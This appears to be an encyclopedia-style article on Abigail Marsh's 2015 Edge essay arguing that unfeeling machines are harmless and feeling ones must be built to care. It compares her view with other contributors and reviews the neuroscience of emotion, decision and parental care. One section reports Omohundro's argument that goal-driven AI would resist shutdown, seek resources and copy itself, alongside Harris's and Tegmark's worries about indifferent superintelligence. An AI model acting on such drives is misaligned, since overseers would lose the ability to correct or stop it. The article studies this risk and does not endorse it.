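# Abigail Marsh's 2015 Edge essay on whether thinking machines could feel and care

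## Marsh's essay and the other answers in the 2015 volume

"Caring Machines" is a short essay by the American psychologist and neuroscientist Abigail Marsh on whether a thinking machine could threaten people. Marsh argues that a machine without feelings would never decide to do anything, and so would be harmless however clever it was. She argues that people could live safely beside a machine with feelings only if it also cared about them.

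Marsh wrote the essay for Edge, a website whose editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked a large group of scientists, writers and artists one question a year. In January 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) links to 186 responses totaling about 131,500 words, which Brockman turned into a book later that year. The title "Caring Machines" comes from the book's contents list, as shown in Perlego's e-book edition, *What to Think About Machines That Think*.

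Brockman added smaller questions to the main one, asking whether such machines have feelings, whether they want civil rights, what sort of government they would pick for us, and whether they and we would belong to each other's "circles of empathy". Marsh touches on nearly all of these. The contributors did not see one another's answers before submitting their own, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro noted in *Edge Essay* (2015), so answers that clash are not replies to each other.

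Marsh was then an associate professor at Georgetown University, where she runs a laboratory on social and affective neuroscience. She studies altruists, especially people who give a kidney to a stranger, and psychopathy, a pattern of traits that includes little remorse or concern for others. In 2014 she published a paper that placed extraordinary altruists and psychopaths at opposite ends of one spectrum. She mentions none of this in the essay, but it helps explain her argument. Her worry about feeling machines is roughly that one could resemble a person with strong psychopathic traits, who can think, want and decide but has little concern for other people.

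### Marsh's argument

Marsh's Edge essay begins with Elliot, a patient described by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. After surgery for a brain tumour, Elliot had severe damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps compare the value of options. He kept his long-term memory, vocabulary, and mathematical and spatial reasoning, which Marsh identifies as the parts of intelligence that computers can replicate. Yet he struggled to decide what to eat for lunch or which colour of pen to use to write the date. According to Marsh, he lost his ability to decide because the injury destroyed his emotional capacities.

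Marsh argues that deciding depends on emotion because to decide is to want one outcome more than another, and wanting is a feeling. Feeling here means conscious emotional experience, such as the pang of desiring or fearing something, and wanting means being drawn to one outcome over another. Her argument depends on wanting being a feeling, but some researchers hold that wanting can occur without any feeling.

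To support this claim, she traces the pang of wanting to activity deep in the brain, especially in the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. The amygdala, a small structure in each temporal lobe, responds to emotionally important signals, including other people's fear. The nucleus accumbens is active when a person expects a reward. Both react to cues that something good or bad may be coming, and both send information forward to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which compares the options and determines the choice.

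Marsh takes an example from the saying about comparing apples and oranges. People easily pick one of the two, even though they have no objective basis for the choice, no "numerical formula" to decide it. They go by a vague sense of wanting one more than the other. Elliot lacks this sense, and Marsh likens him to people with severe depression who experience anhedonia, the loss of pleasure or of the expectation of pleasure. Such people may stay in bed for days because they don't expect to enjoy anything they could get up and do.

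Marsh then writes that we have "nothing to fear from machines that can think unless they can also ..." A machine may solve problems, but making a decision is different, and a machine that neither wants nor fears any outcome will stay indifferent to questions of civil rights or government, which are Brockman's own examples. It will be permanently anhedonic, and will no more rise up than a bedbound patient will. She also thinks feeling machines are unlikely soon, because neuroscientists are so far from understanding how subjective experience arises in a brain.

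The last paragraph of the essay considers what follows if she is wrong about that. Humans understand what others feel and, "more profoundly", care about it. To care, in this sense, is to be moved to protect or improve another's welfare for that other's sake. Marsh thinks caring probably began as the ancient machinery, found in mammals and birds, that stops parents from eating or abandoning their young. She writes that dolphins and sharks can both feel, but only dolphins feel for others, and dolphins have often protected human swimmers, sometimes from sharks. She concludes that anyone who builds a machine that feels must make it feel for others too, as dolphins do.

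Marsh never uses the word "empathy" in the essay, although Brockman used it in his prompt. Psychologists use the word for at least two things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another is feeling, with or without caring about it. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when someone's pain distresses an onlooker. Marsh's "understanding" is the cognitive kind, and she ranks it below caring. Sharing a feeling is also different from caring, because a distressed onlooker may leave the room instead of helping. On Marsh's view, a machine would not be any safer for reading human emotions perfectly, and it might be better at doing harm.

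Marsh makes two claims. A machine that cannot feel poses no danger, and a machine that can feel but does not care poses a grave one. Either claim could be false while the other is true. If an unfeeling machine turned out to be able to choose and act, the first claim would be false, but her advice about caring would still hold and would seem to cover more machines than she had in mind. The advice would also be harder to follow, because caring as she describes it is itself something felt.

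The argument is weakest in its use of wanting, which in the essay both ranks the options and is an experience. In people the two usually occur together, and Marsh uses Elliot's case to argue that without the experience there is no ranking. But if a decision requires only the ranking, a machine might be able to rank options without the experience. Near the end she also writes of machines that can feel and can "therefore" make decisions. This treats feeling as sufficient for making decisions, while Elliot's case could support only the claim that it is necessary.

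### Contributors who expect no hostile motives

Several contributors reach Marsh's reassuring conclusion, mostly by different arguments. Pinker (2015), a psychologist at Harvard, describes intelligence in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* as the ability to find new means to a goal that comes from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. The human appetite for domination is a product of natural selection in one species of primate, and he sees no reason for it to appear in a machine.

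Marsh could accept all of that but not Pinker's account of motivation. He calls motivation "a kind of feedback and control", in which a system compares the current state with a target and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does. On this account a machine can have motives without feeling anything, and Pinker treats conscious experience as a separate puzzle that the computational theory of mind has never solved. His optimism therefore has to rest on engineers building in safeguards, as the makers of table saws do, and on progress being slow enough for them to correct mistakes. Either expectation could turn out to be wrong even if no machine ever acquires a feeling.

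Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gives emotion a larger role in his Edge answer, describing emotions as shortcuts that evolution built into us. We eat because we feel hungry, without calculating the caloric value of food, and we feel jealous without working out the genetic cost of raising another man's child. Shermer argues that because nobody has designed such emotions into computers, it will never occur to a computer to turn on us. His view resembles Marsh's, but a shortcut is a quick way of doing something that could also be done slowly. If emotions save us a calculation, a fast enough machine could do the calculation and skip the emotion. Marsh says that for apples and oranges there is no calculation to skip. Two years later Shermer (2017) came closer to her premise, writing that a computer that "wants" to do something would have to have emotions. A reply in the *Bulletin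 of the Atomic Scientists* disputed that a superintelligence would need emotions or consciousness to be a threat.

The nearest thing in the volume to Marsh's claim about unfeeling machines is an answer by the social psychologist Roy Baumeister, and its online title almost states it. Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, argues that a machine could become a threat only as an independent agent, making choices against its user's wishes. In animals, he writes, agency grew up to serve wants, and wants began with the things that keep a creature alive. A computer is not alive and did not evolve, so it has no stake in its own survival and nothing for an agent to serve. (If computers did want to last, he adds, their anger would fall on the computer industry, which keeps replacing them.)

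Baumeister and Marsh agree that a machine that wants nothing is no threat, but Marsh thinks wanting comes from feeling, while Baumeister thinks it comes from the struggle to stay alive. Baumeister's reassurance would therefore no longer apply to a machine that acquired some reason to keep itself running, even if it felt nothing about stopping.

All these answers leave a gap, which the AI researcher Joscha Bach points to in an essay excerpted in Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015). Bach agrees that intelligence brings no motives, but he expects artificial minds to take on, at least at first, the motives of the companies and governments that use them. A machine with no motives of its own can therefore still do great harm on someone's behalf. Marsh's sentence about having nothing to fear is too broad if it covers that case, though her argument concerns only what a machine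 might decide for itself.

### Contributors who think goals are enough

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris contradicts Marsh most directly. He writes on Edge that whether a superhuman machine would be conscious is an open question, but that "conscious or not" it might well develop goals incompatible with ours. He imagines a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but running a million times faster. It would do about 20,000 years of human intellectual work in a week, and Harris asks whether it would remain content to take instructions. He does not explain how such a machine would acquire goals of its own. He also worries that even a perfectly obedient machine could put most people out of work, or lead to war between states that feared losing the race to build it.

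Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he lists the belief that machines have no goals among the popular errors about AI. He points out that programmers give many AI systems goals and make them pursue those goals as effectively as possible. He grants that AI is not malevolent by nature but argues that it could still harm people, just as people building a hydroelectric dam would destroy an anthill on the site without hating ants.

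The anthill example resembles Marsh's shark, which bears swimmers no malice but has no concern for them. Tegmark and Marsh both fear a powerful and indifferent machine, but they disagree about whether it must be able to feel to be dangerous. Marsh thinks it must, because a machine that felt nothing would never build the dam.

It is Omohundro who supplies the reasoning that Harris and Tegmark leave out. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, starts from the theory of rational agents, which grew out of the economics of John von Neumann and others in the 1940s. In its usual form the theory gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)* for how desirable it is. The value of an action *a* is then

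EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U(o)*,

the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability given that action times its desirability. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Doing this exactly costs too much computation, so Omohundro describes AI systems as approximating it with limited resources.

This is a numerical formula of the kind Marsh says does not exist. If the apple is given a 3 and the orange a 2, the machine takes the apple. She could fairly reply that the formula does not specify where those numbers come from. Feelings plausibly supply them in people, while a programmer can supply them in a machine. One might then insist that the programmer made the decision and the machine only carried it out.

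Omohundro's next argument makes that reply hard to defend. Almost any goal, he argues, brings with it subgoals that nobody put in, which he calls "rational drives". Most systems will achieve their goals better if they avoid being switched off, gain computing power and money, and make copies of themselves. His standard example, in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, even without a fear of death. This also answers Baumeister, because the robot's reason to survive follows from its goal of playing chess. Omohundro extends the argument to companies, insect hives and bacteria, but allows exceptions for odd goals such as turning oneself off.

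This argument concerns idealised agents and leaves open how closely a real machine would resemble one. Still, Marsh doesn't answer it, since she never considers a machine that ranks outcomes without feeling anything about them. Even so, the two propose similar remedies. Omohundro regards human moral emotions as an internal mechanism for cooperation, and law and politics as an external one. He wants to extend both to machines, whereas Marsh asks only for the internal one.

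### Contributors who look to emotion, empathy or a sense of self

Other contributors also hoped that something like fellow feeling would keep machines safe, but few meant what Marsh means by caring. The scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross, whose essay sits next to hers in the book, argues that intelligent behaviour may come from a drive to keep as many future options open as possible. He says machines with that drive should have "great empathy for humans", because understanding our feelings will help them reach goals that need our cooperation, and should avoid destruction because it is hard to undo. This is cognitive empathy that serves the machine's own ends and lasts only as long as the cooperation is useful. Wissner-Gross seems to see the difficulty, since he suggests making machines safer by designing them to maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own.

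The essay on the other side of Marsh's, by the psychologist Molly Crockett, considers a different use of empathy, which is comparing one person's experience with another's. In *Could Thinking Machines Bridge The Empathy Gap?*, Crockett (2015) observes that nobody can feel another person's experience directly, and that the pang we get when someone stubs a toe is only a simulation. So people cannot tell which of two champagne lovers would enjoy the last glass more, and they cannot make the comparisons that a moral theory based on maximising total welfare requires. She quotes Jeremy Bentham, who compared adding up different people's happiness to adding apples to pears. Perhaps a machine could put everyone's preferences on a common scale and use it to work out, for instance, a fair redistribution of wealth.

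Marsh and Crockett both address the lack of a formula for comparing unlike things. Marsh takes it as a reason why choosers must feel, while Crockett hopes a machine will find a formula and adds that the machine's preferences need not resemble human ones. But a machine could compare everyone's welfare accurately without being moved to improve it, and Crockett leaves that problem to the people who write the code.

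Tracy and Laurin (2015), in *Will Thinking Machines Think About Themselves?*, describe how machines might come to care without anyone designing them to. The two psychologists imagine machines that control their own electricity and bandwidth and compete for them. Those able to form alliances would do best, and so might develop selves, as social animals did. Having a self lets us recognise that others have selves, which makes empathy possible, and empathy might oblige machines to care about us. Marsh's ranking gives reason to doubt this last step, because it is possible to recognise a mind without caring about it. Another problem is that the machines form alliances with other machines, whose minds they can read directly, and nothing in the competition rewards them for treating humans the same way. Tracy and Laurin end by wondering whether we can expect more empathy from super-smart machines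 than many humans now show.

Kate Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, raises a harder problem for the mechanical dolphin in her essay *In Our Own Image* (2015). She argues that machines that work among people will need the whole range of emotions, including rage and jealousy. She considers it unanswerable whether they would feel these emotions, whereas Marsh holds that an unfelt emotion could not move anybody to act. Jeffery thinks designers could limit the emotions so that a machine never hurt a human, but such a machine would be open to exploitation, and owners would soon remove the limits to gain an advantage over other owners. She expects machines to end up about as ethical as we are, mostly honest but with lapses when nobody seems to be looking. Marsh writes as though the builder's choice between dolphin and shark settles the matter, while Jeffery argues that owners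 will also shape how the machine behaves.

Like Marsh, the Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders starts from parental care, but in his account humans do the caring. His Edge essay *Love* notes that the animals with the greatest capacity to process information are mammals, whose young learn by trial and error under the protection of their elders. He argues that machines will need the same upbringing, in something "more like a kindergarten than a hi-tech lab", and will grow up benevolent if left free to act from their own will. He expects this because people in economic games tend to cooperate when they act without hesitating, and because unselfishness is beneficial in the long run. Both findings concern creatures that already have the mammalian equipment for caring. A shark given the same upbringing would presumably still lack that equipment, which Marsh demands that builders put into machines.

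### Two answers close to Marsh's own science

Two essays draw on the same research on emotion that Marsh does, but neither quite supports her. In *Organic Versus Artifactual Thinking*, the psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo (2015) consider a hiker who meets a mountain lion. The hiker seems to have two streams of experience, one of thoughts ("I need to stay calm") and one of feelings such as fear. Gruber and Saucedo argue that a single process, cognitive and emotional at once, underlies both streams, and that pure cognition is at best something we can extract from it. They see no good evidence that machines process information this way, and conclude that machine thinking differs in kind from ours.

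Gruber and Saucedo's view that human thinking is one blended process agrees with Marsh that human choice is steeped in feeling, but it is hard to reconcile with her use of Elliot. For him to stand for a computer, with all the intelligence and none of the emotion, his thinking must have survived the injury intact. If human thinking is one blended process, then Elliot has a damaged version of it, and a computer never had it. Whatever stops him from choosing lunch might not stop a machine that works on other principles. Gruber and Saucedo do not draw this conclusion, and they make no claim about danger.

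In *The Robot With A Hidden Agenda*, Brian Knutson (2015), a neuroscientist at Stanford, asks what would turn an automaton, which follows its maker's orders, into an agent with an agenda of its own. His answer is self-interest. He argues that looking human is not enough and that self-awareness is not necessary. Humans need not even know their goals, because emotions "can stand in for self-interest" and steer them. To build a self-interested robot, one would give it the goals of surviving and reproducing, let it learn what serves them, and drive it to act on what it learned.

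Knutson's view is partly Marsh's in an engineer's terms. Emotion moves humans to act, and an agent with its own interests and no regard for anyone else's is dangerous. But if emotions stand in for goals, a builder can install the goals and leave the emotions out. Knutson's own example of the damage simple drives can do is the computer virus, which nobody thinks has feelings. Marsh would have the builders of such a machine teach it to care, whereas Knutson would have them think twice before building it.

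## Evidence from patients and experiments on whether deciding requires feeling

Marsh's first claim starts from a single patient, Elliot, who in her account cannot choose a pen. Antonio Damasio examined Elliot, and his description of him in *Descartes' Error* (1994) is harder to reconcile with her argument.

### Elliot's case

Elliot was in his thirties, a husband and father with a good job at a business firm, when he began to have severe headaches and neglect his work. He had a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange and was pressing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was greatest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. On the right, it also included the white matter at the core of the lobe, so much of the right frontal cortex no longer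 worked.

He recovered physically but needed prompting to get going in the morning. If he had a client's documents to sort, he might stop and read one of them all day, or spend an afternoon wondering whether to sort by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, and so did later employers. He ignored his friends' warnings, went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He divorced, married a woman his family disapproved of, and divorced again.

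Yet tests found almost nothing wrong with Elliot. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention and language were intact. Damasio expected him to fail a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule without warning, as people with frontal damage often do, but he passed it easily. He could suggest ways to calm a spouse after breaking their flower pot, predict how a social situation would turn out, and reason well about moral dilemmas. After one session in which he had come up with plenty of sensible options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

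At first, Elliot's emotions seemed merely restrained to Damasio. But Elliot described his own ruin like a spectator, and Damasio felt that the story pained him more than it did Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that such things no longer moved him as they had before his illness. Damasio began to suspect that without emotion Elliot could not assign different values to different options, which left his choices "hopelessly flat".

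Elliot's case shows that a person can keep the intelligence that tests measure and still lose the ability to run his life. It can't show that the loss of feeling was the cause, because the same injury could have dulled his emotions and separately damaged something else that decisions need. Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with this kind of damage and found poor decisions and flat emotion together in every one. That makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show whether either problem caused the other. As Maia and McClelland (2005) later pointed out, the damaged region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas. An injury usually damages several of them at once.

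### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis. When an option resembles a choice that once ended badly, the body briefly re-enacts some of the unpleasant state that followed, and the person has a bad gut feeling about the option. This feeling "marks" the option, and the person may drop it before weighing costs and benefits. A good feeling draws attention to an option in the same way. People acquire most of these markers in childhood, through reward and punishment, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links each type of situation to its bodily state. Sometimes the brain only simulates the bodily state, without the body re-enacting it.

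In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio gives two arguments for why people need somatic markers. The first is that calculation alone would take too long. A business owner deciding whether to meet a client who is also a best friend's enemy would have to convert money and friendship into a common measure, at several points in the future, and would lose track of the sums. This argument depends on the limits of human attention and memory, so it might not apply to a chooser with a much larger memory. The second argument is more general and is close to Marsh's reasoning. Options have to be ranked, ranking them takes criteria, and somatic markers supply the criteria. The first two steps seem true of any chooser, but the third is a hypothesis about human beings.

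Damasio also claims less for feeling than Marsh does. He writes that somatic markers can work covertly and that "a good number of our daily decisions apparently proceed without feelings." For Marsh, wanting is a felt pang, so a covert marker would not count as wanting.

In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, the philosophers Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues, some stronger than others. The versions differ on whether markers are necessary for deciding or only help, whether they make decisions faster, more accurate, or both, and at which of five stages they act, from noticing that a decision is due to carrying it out. Marsh's argument requires one of the strongest versions, with the added condition that the feeling is conscious.

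### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's student Antoine Bechara devised a card game to bring the patients' troubles into the laboratory. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the penalties in A and B are much larger. Over ten cards the results are:

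A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

The players don't know any of this, or that the game will end after 100 cards. Healthy players try all four decks and often prefer A and B at first, but usually move to C and D within the first thirty cards. Patients with ventromedial damage drew more and more from A and B, and halfway through the game they were bankrupt and borrowing again. Elliot, who called himself a cautious person, played this way too. By the end he knew which decks were bad, but a few months later he made the same mistakes with new cards.

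The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes a person sweat slightly. All the players responded after winning or losing. Healthy players also began to respond in the five seconds before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients did not. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* that healthy players developed these early responses, and began to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were good. Some patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

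Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked only open questions, such as what the players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland instead gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck and estimated its usual win, its chance of a loss and the average size of the loss. Each time, most of them knew which decks had paid best so far, and nearly all those who were choosing well could give figures that justified the choice. If anything, they knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. These results removed the need for an unconscious bodily signal to explain how healthy people play, although Maia and McClelland tested no patients and took no skin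 measurements.

In reply, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, argued that players' knowledge of the decks didn't matter to their hypothesis, which is that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. They also questioned whether this knowledge causes the skin responses, since patients who knew which decks were bad showed none.

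There was another explanation for the patients' choices. The order of the cards makes decks A and B look better early in the game, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland argue that this result counts against Damasio's hypothesis, since patients without somatic markers should have struggled with the reshuffled game too. Bechara's group had answered that giving up a habit that was once rewarded requires a stop signal, which is itself a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland respond that the region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and so does not need to send the signal through the body.

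Reviewers still disagree. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) reports that defenders of Damasio's hypothesis consider none of the objections fatal, while *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) rejects the idea that decisions depend on feedback from the body. Neither position gives Marsh much support. If Damasio is right, the signals that steer choice can be unconscious. If his critics are right, the patients in this game mainly have trouble changing their estimate of what a deck is worth, and nobody has shown that doing so requires feeling.

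### Whether such patients can decide

Elliot made many decisions after his operation, including choosing a business partner, investing his savings and remarrying. But Marsh's example of a man who can't decide on lunch has a basis in the first report on him, which Damasio and Paul Eslinger published in 1985. Linquist and Bartol quote its description of Elliot spending hours on where to dine, comparing seating plans and menus and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, without being able to choose. They also quote a passage in which he answers moral problems sensibly and without hesitation. They think that his ability to compare options probably survived, and that he had trouble noticing when a decision was due, or acting on it. According to the 1985 report, nothing seemed ready to propel him into the day's routine when he woke. That resembles Marsh's patient who stays in bed, but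 on Linquist and Bartol's reading emotion gets people to act, whereas Marsh's argument depends on emotion ranking the options.

Damasio offered another patient in *Descartes' Error* two dates for his next visit, and the man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left. The day before, he had driven to the laboratory over ice. A woman ahead of him skidded, panicked, braked and went into a ditch, but he crossed the same patch calmly by following the correct procedure. Driving on ice takes a series of quick decisions, and he made them better because he wasn't afraid. Bechara and colleagues accept that such patients do better than healthy people on certain tasks.

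Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also appears to change some moral judgements and leave others intact. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 hypothetical scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage, twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The ventromedial patients answered like everyone else when a scenario had no moral content or when the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person and away from five. Like the others, they also rejected abandoning a baby merely to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed on 13 hard cases that involved doing something terrible with one's own hands to save others, such as smothering one's baby so that a group survives. Their odds of approving such acts were nearly five times those of the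 healthy group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the usual horror at the act and fell back on an explicit rule about saving more lives. The study had only six such patients, and agreeing to a hypothetical killing is not the same as carrying it out. Still, the patients were able to decide within the 25 seconds allowed for each final question.

These people also had emotions, although they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues note that in an earlier study, patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. In one of Damasio's early experiments, such patients had no skin response to disturbing pictures when they looked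 in silence, but Linquist and Bartol point out that they responded normally when they described the pictures aloud. These patients still feel a good deal, so their choices can't show how a being that feels nothing would decide.

Ventromedial damage does seem to make people's choices less consistent. In a study published in 2007, Fellows and Farah asked people which they preferred in simple pairs, such as two foods or two colours. Patients with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more than other people, for instance preferring A to B and B to C but then C to A. Nathalie Camille and colleagues followed this up in 2011 with choices between bundles of snacks at changing prices. Someone who picks one bundle when they could afford another should not later pick the second when the first costs less. The patients broke this rule more often than the comparison groups. They always chose something,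 but their choices were harder to explain by one stable set of preferences.

### Apples, oranges and a common scale

These results suggest that the intact region helps to keep a steady measure of what things are worth. Marsh denies that people use any formula to compare apples with oranges, but research on the value of options has found something like one. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, then for that monkey

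V(one drop of A) = 3 × V(one drop of B),

where V is the value it places on the juice. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the region that Elliot lost, some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the juice on offer or the juice chosen. They did so wherever the juices appeared on the screen and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes.

In their 2011 paper *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reported a human parallel. Hungry and thirsty volunteers made risky choices involving money, food and water, some of them in a brain scanner. Some brain areas tracked mainly the value of food and others mainly that of money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked both on one scale, so a snack and a sum of money that a person valued equally produced similar activity there.

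Marsh could accept most of this. She wrote that people have no *objective* basis for preferring the apple, and these values are subjective, since they differ from one monkey or volunteer to the next. She also puts the final comparison in the same part of the brain. The activity might be the physical side of the vague sense of wanting she describes. But she took the absence of a formula as evidence that feeling must make the choice, and that evidence is now much weaker. A brain that holds a number for each option can compare the numbers, and neither experiment shows whether the comparison must be felt.

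### Wanting without feeling

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, have argued since the 1990s that wanting and liking are separate processes. Rats lick their lips at sugar much as human babies do, which researchers treat as a sign of liking. When Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward circuits, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Raising dopamine can make animals work harder for a reward without appearing to like it more. Berridge and Robinson see the same separation in addiction, where people may crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

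This alone does not refute Marsh, because people feel cravings, and she never equated wanting with pleasure. The further idea that a reward can motivate people without any conscious desire is a more direct challenge to her view.

Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger tested that idea in people in 2005. Volunteers judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, a happy or angry one flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Afterwards they could pour themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty volunteers exposed to happy faces poured and drank more than those exposed to angry ones, and in a second experiment they were willing to pay more for the drink. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, so the faces had altered how much they wanted the drink without producing a feeling they could report.

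A rating scale may miss a faint or passing feeling, and other results from this kind of priming research have been hard to replicate. The faces also had this effect only on thirsty people, who presumably felt their thirst. The experiment therefore suggests that an unfelt process can change how much a person wants something, but it doesn't show whether a person could want something without feeling anything at all.

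### Depression and effort

Marsh's comparison with severe depression holds up better than her use of Elliot. People with depression often find sweet tastes as pleasant as other people do, which suggests that, for many of them, the drive to pursue pleasure is more impaired than the capacity to feel it. In 2009, Michael Treadway and colleagues repeatedly had volunteers choose between an easy button-pressing task for a small reward and a much harder one for a larger reward. Those with more signs of anhedonia chose the hard task less often. Treadway's group later found the same reluctance in patients with major depression. This fits Marsh's account of people who stay in bed because they expect too little from getting up.

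The reluctance is a matter of degree, though. In a study released in 2024, Vincent Valton and colleagues offered people virtual apples for squeezing a grip. Volunteers who were depressed or had recovered from depression turned down more offers than other people. According to the researchers' analysis, the size of the reward and the effort required influenced them about as much as they influenced others, but they were less willing to accept offers overall. They were still weighing the offers, and declining one is also a choice. Depression also involves a lot of feeling, much of it painful, so a depressed person is a poor model for a machine that feels nothing.

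### How much of the first claim survives

Marsh's view of people is well supported. Emotion plays a large part in human choice, and when brain damage disturbs it, people may choose badly, inconsistently or with unusual coolness. Her conclusion about machines needs more support because it covers every possible chooser, while the evidence comes from creatures that feel and whose decisions were shaped by feeling long before any injury.

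*Descartes' Error* describes bumblebees making choices that Damasio considers unconscious. A bumblebee can learn in as few as three visits which colour of flower is likely to hold nectar, and it prefers a high expected gain and a low risk. Damasio explains this with a reward detector and a chemical signal that biases the bee's movements the next time it sees that colour. Some biologists now suspect that bees do feel something, so the bee may not be a clear counterexample. But the mechanism would work whether or not any experience accompanied it. To keep her first claim, Marsh would have to show that such a mechanism never amounts to deciding, or that it cannot exist without feeling, and studies of injured or depressed people can't show either.

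## Evidence from brain imaging and animals on where caring comes from

Marsh bases her advice about caring on a separate idea about evolution. She thinks people help strangers using brain systems that first evolved to make parents protect their young. If so, intelligence and desire do not by themselves produce caring, and an intelligent animal or person may care little about others. Much of Marsh's research is on people who seem to care unusually little or unusually much.

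### From helpless young to strangers

The hypothesis begins with the fact that newborn mammals die unless an adult looks after them. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* (2020), a review that Marsh co-wrote, gives a central role to oxytocin, a hormone that only mammals have. Mothers' oxytocin production changes during pregnancy, and both mothers' and fathers' oxytocin levels correspond to the quality of their care.

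Biologists know the steps from an infant's cry to a parent's response mainly from mice and rats. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes these steps. A mother mouse hears a lost pup's ultrasonic calls and uses smell to help find it. Regions linked to the amygdala turn these signals into a motive to care for the pup, avoid it or attack it. The medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, drives the caring response. It is thought to make contact with the pup rewarding by acting on dopamine cells that connect to the nucleus accumbens. It also acts on a midbrain region that produces the movements of grooming the pup and carrying it home. Rats with damage to the medial preoptic area stop grooming and carrying their pups, although they still move and perceive normally.

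Marsh wrote that this machinery keeps parents from eating or abandoning their young, which is close to literally true. Jamieson and Kohl describe a second group of neurons that promotes attacks on infants. This group and the neurons that promote care suppress each other. Male mice that have never mated typically attack pups. Repeated contact can make an adult that ignored or attacked pups care for them reliably, even without the hormones of pregnancy. Hunger can make females that have never mated neglect or attack pups, but it doesn't make them attack if they are already used to pups.

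Stephanie Preston, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, extended this account to human rescuers. In *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, Buchanan and Preston (2014) point out that the system can lead even animals without young of their own to retrieve and protect unrelated infants. They suggest that it also moves people to run into burning buildings or jump into icy water. On this view, people help most readily when a victim, like a helpless infant, is vulnerable, distressed and in need of help they can give at once. Preston and her colleagues later tested the idea with brain scans in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (2023) and described the results as "preliminary support".

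Marsh also proposes that a frightened adult may set off the same protective response as a baby, because wide eyes and raised brows make a frightened face look somewhat like a baby's. This is one reason her experiments often use pictures of fearful faces.

The best evidence for a link between parenting and helping came from a mouse study published eleven years after her essay. Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time grooming stressed adults. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, when the researchers silenced the neurons in the medial preoptic area that had been active during contact with pups, the mice groomed stressed adults less. The paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* reprints, adds that neurons active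 while a mouse comforted an adult were also necessary for grooming pups. Both kinds of grooming released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

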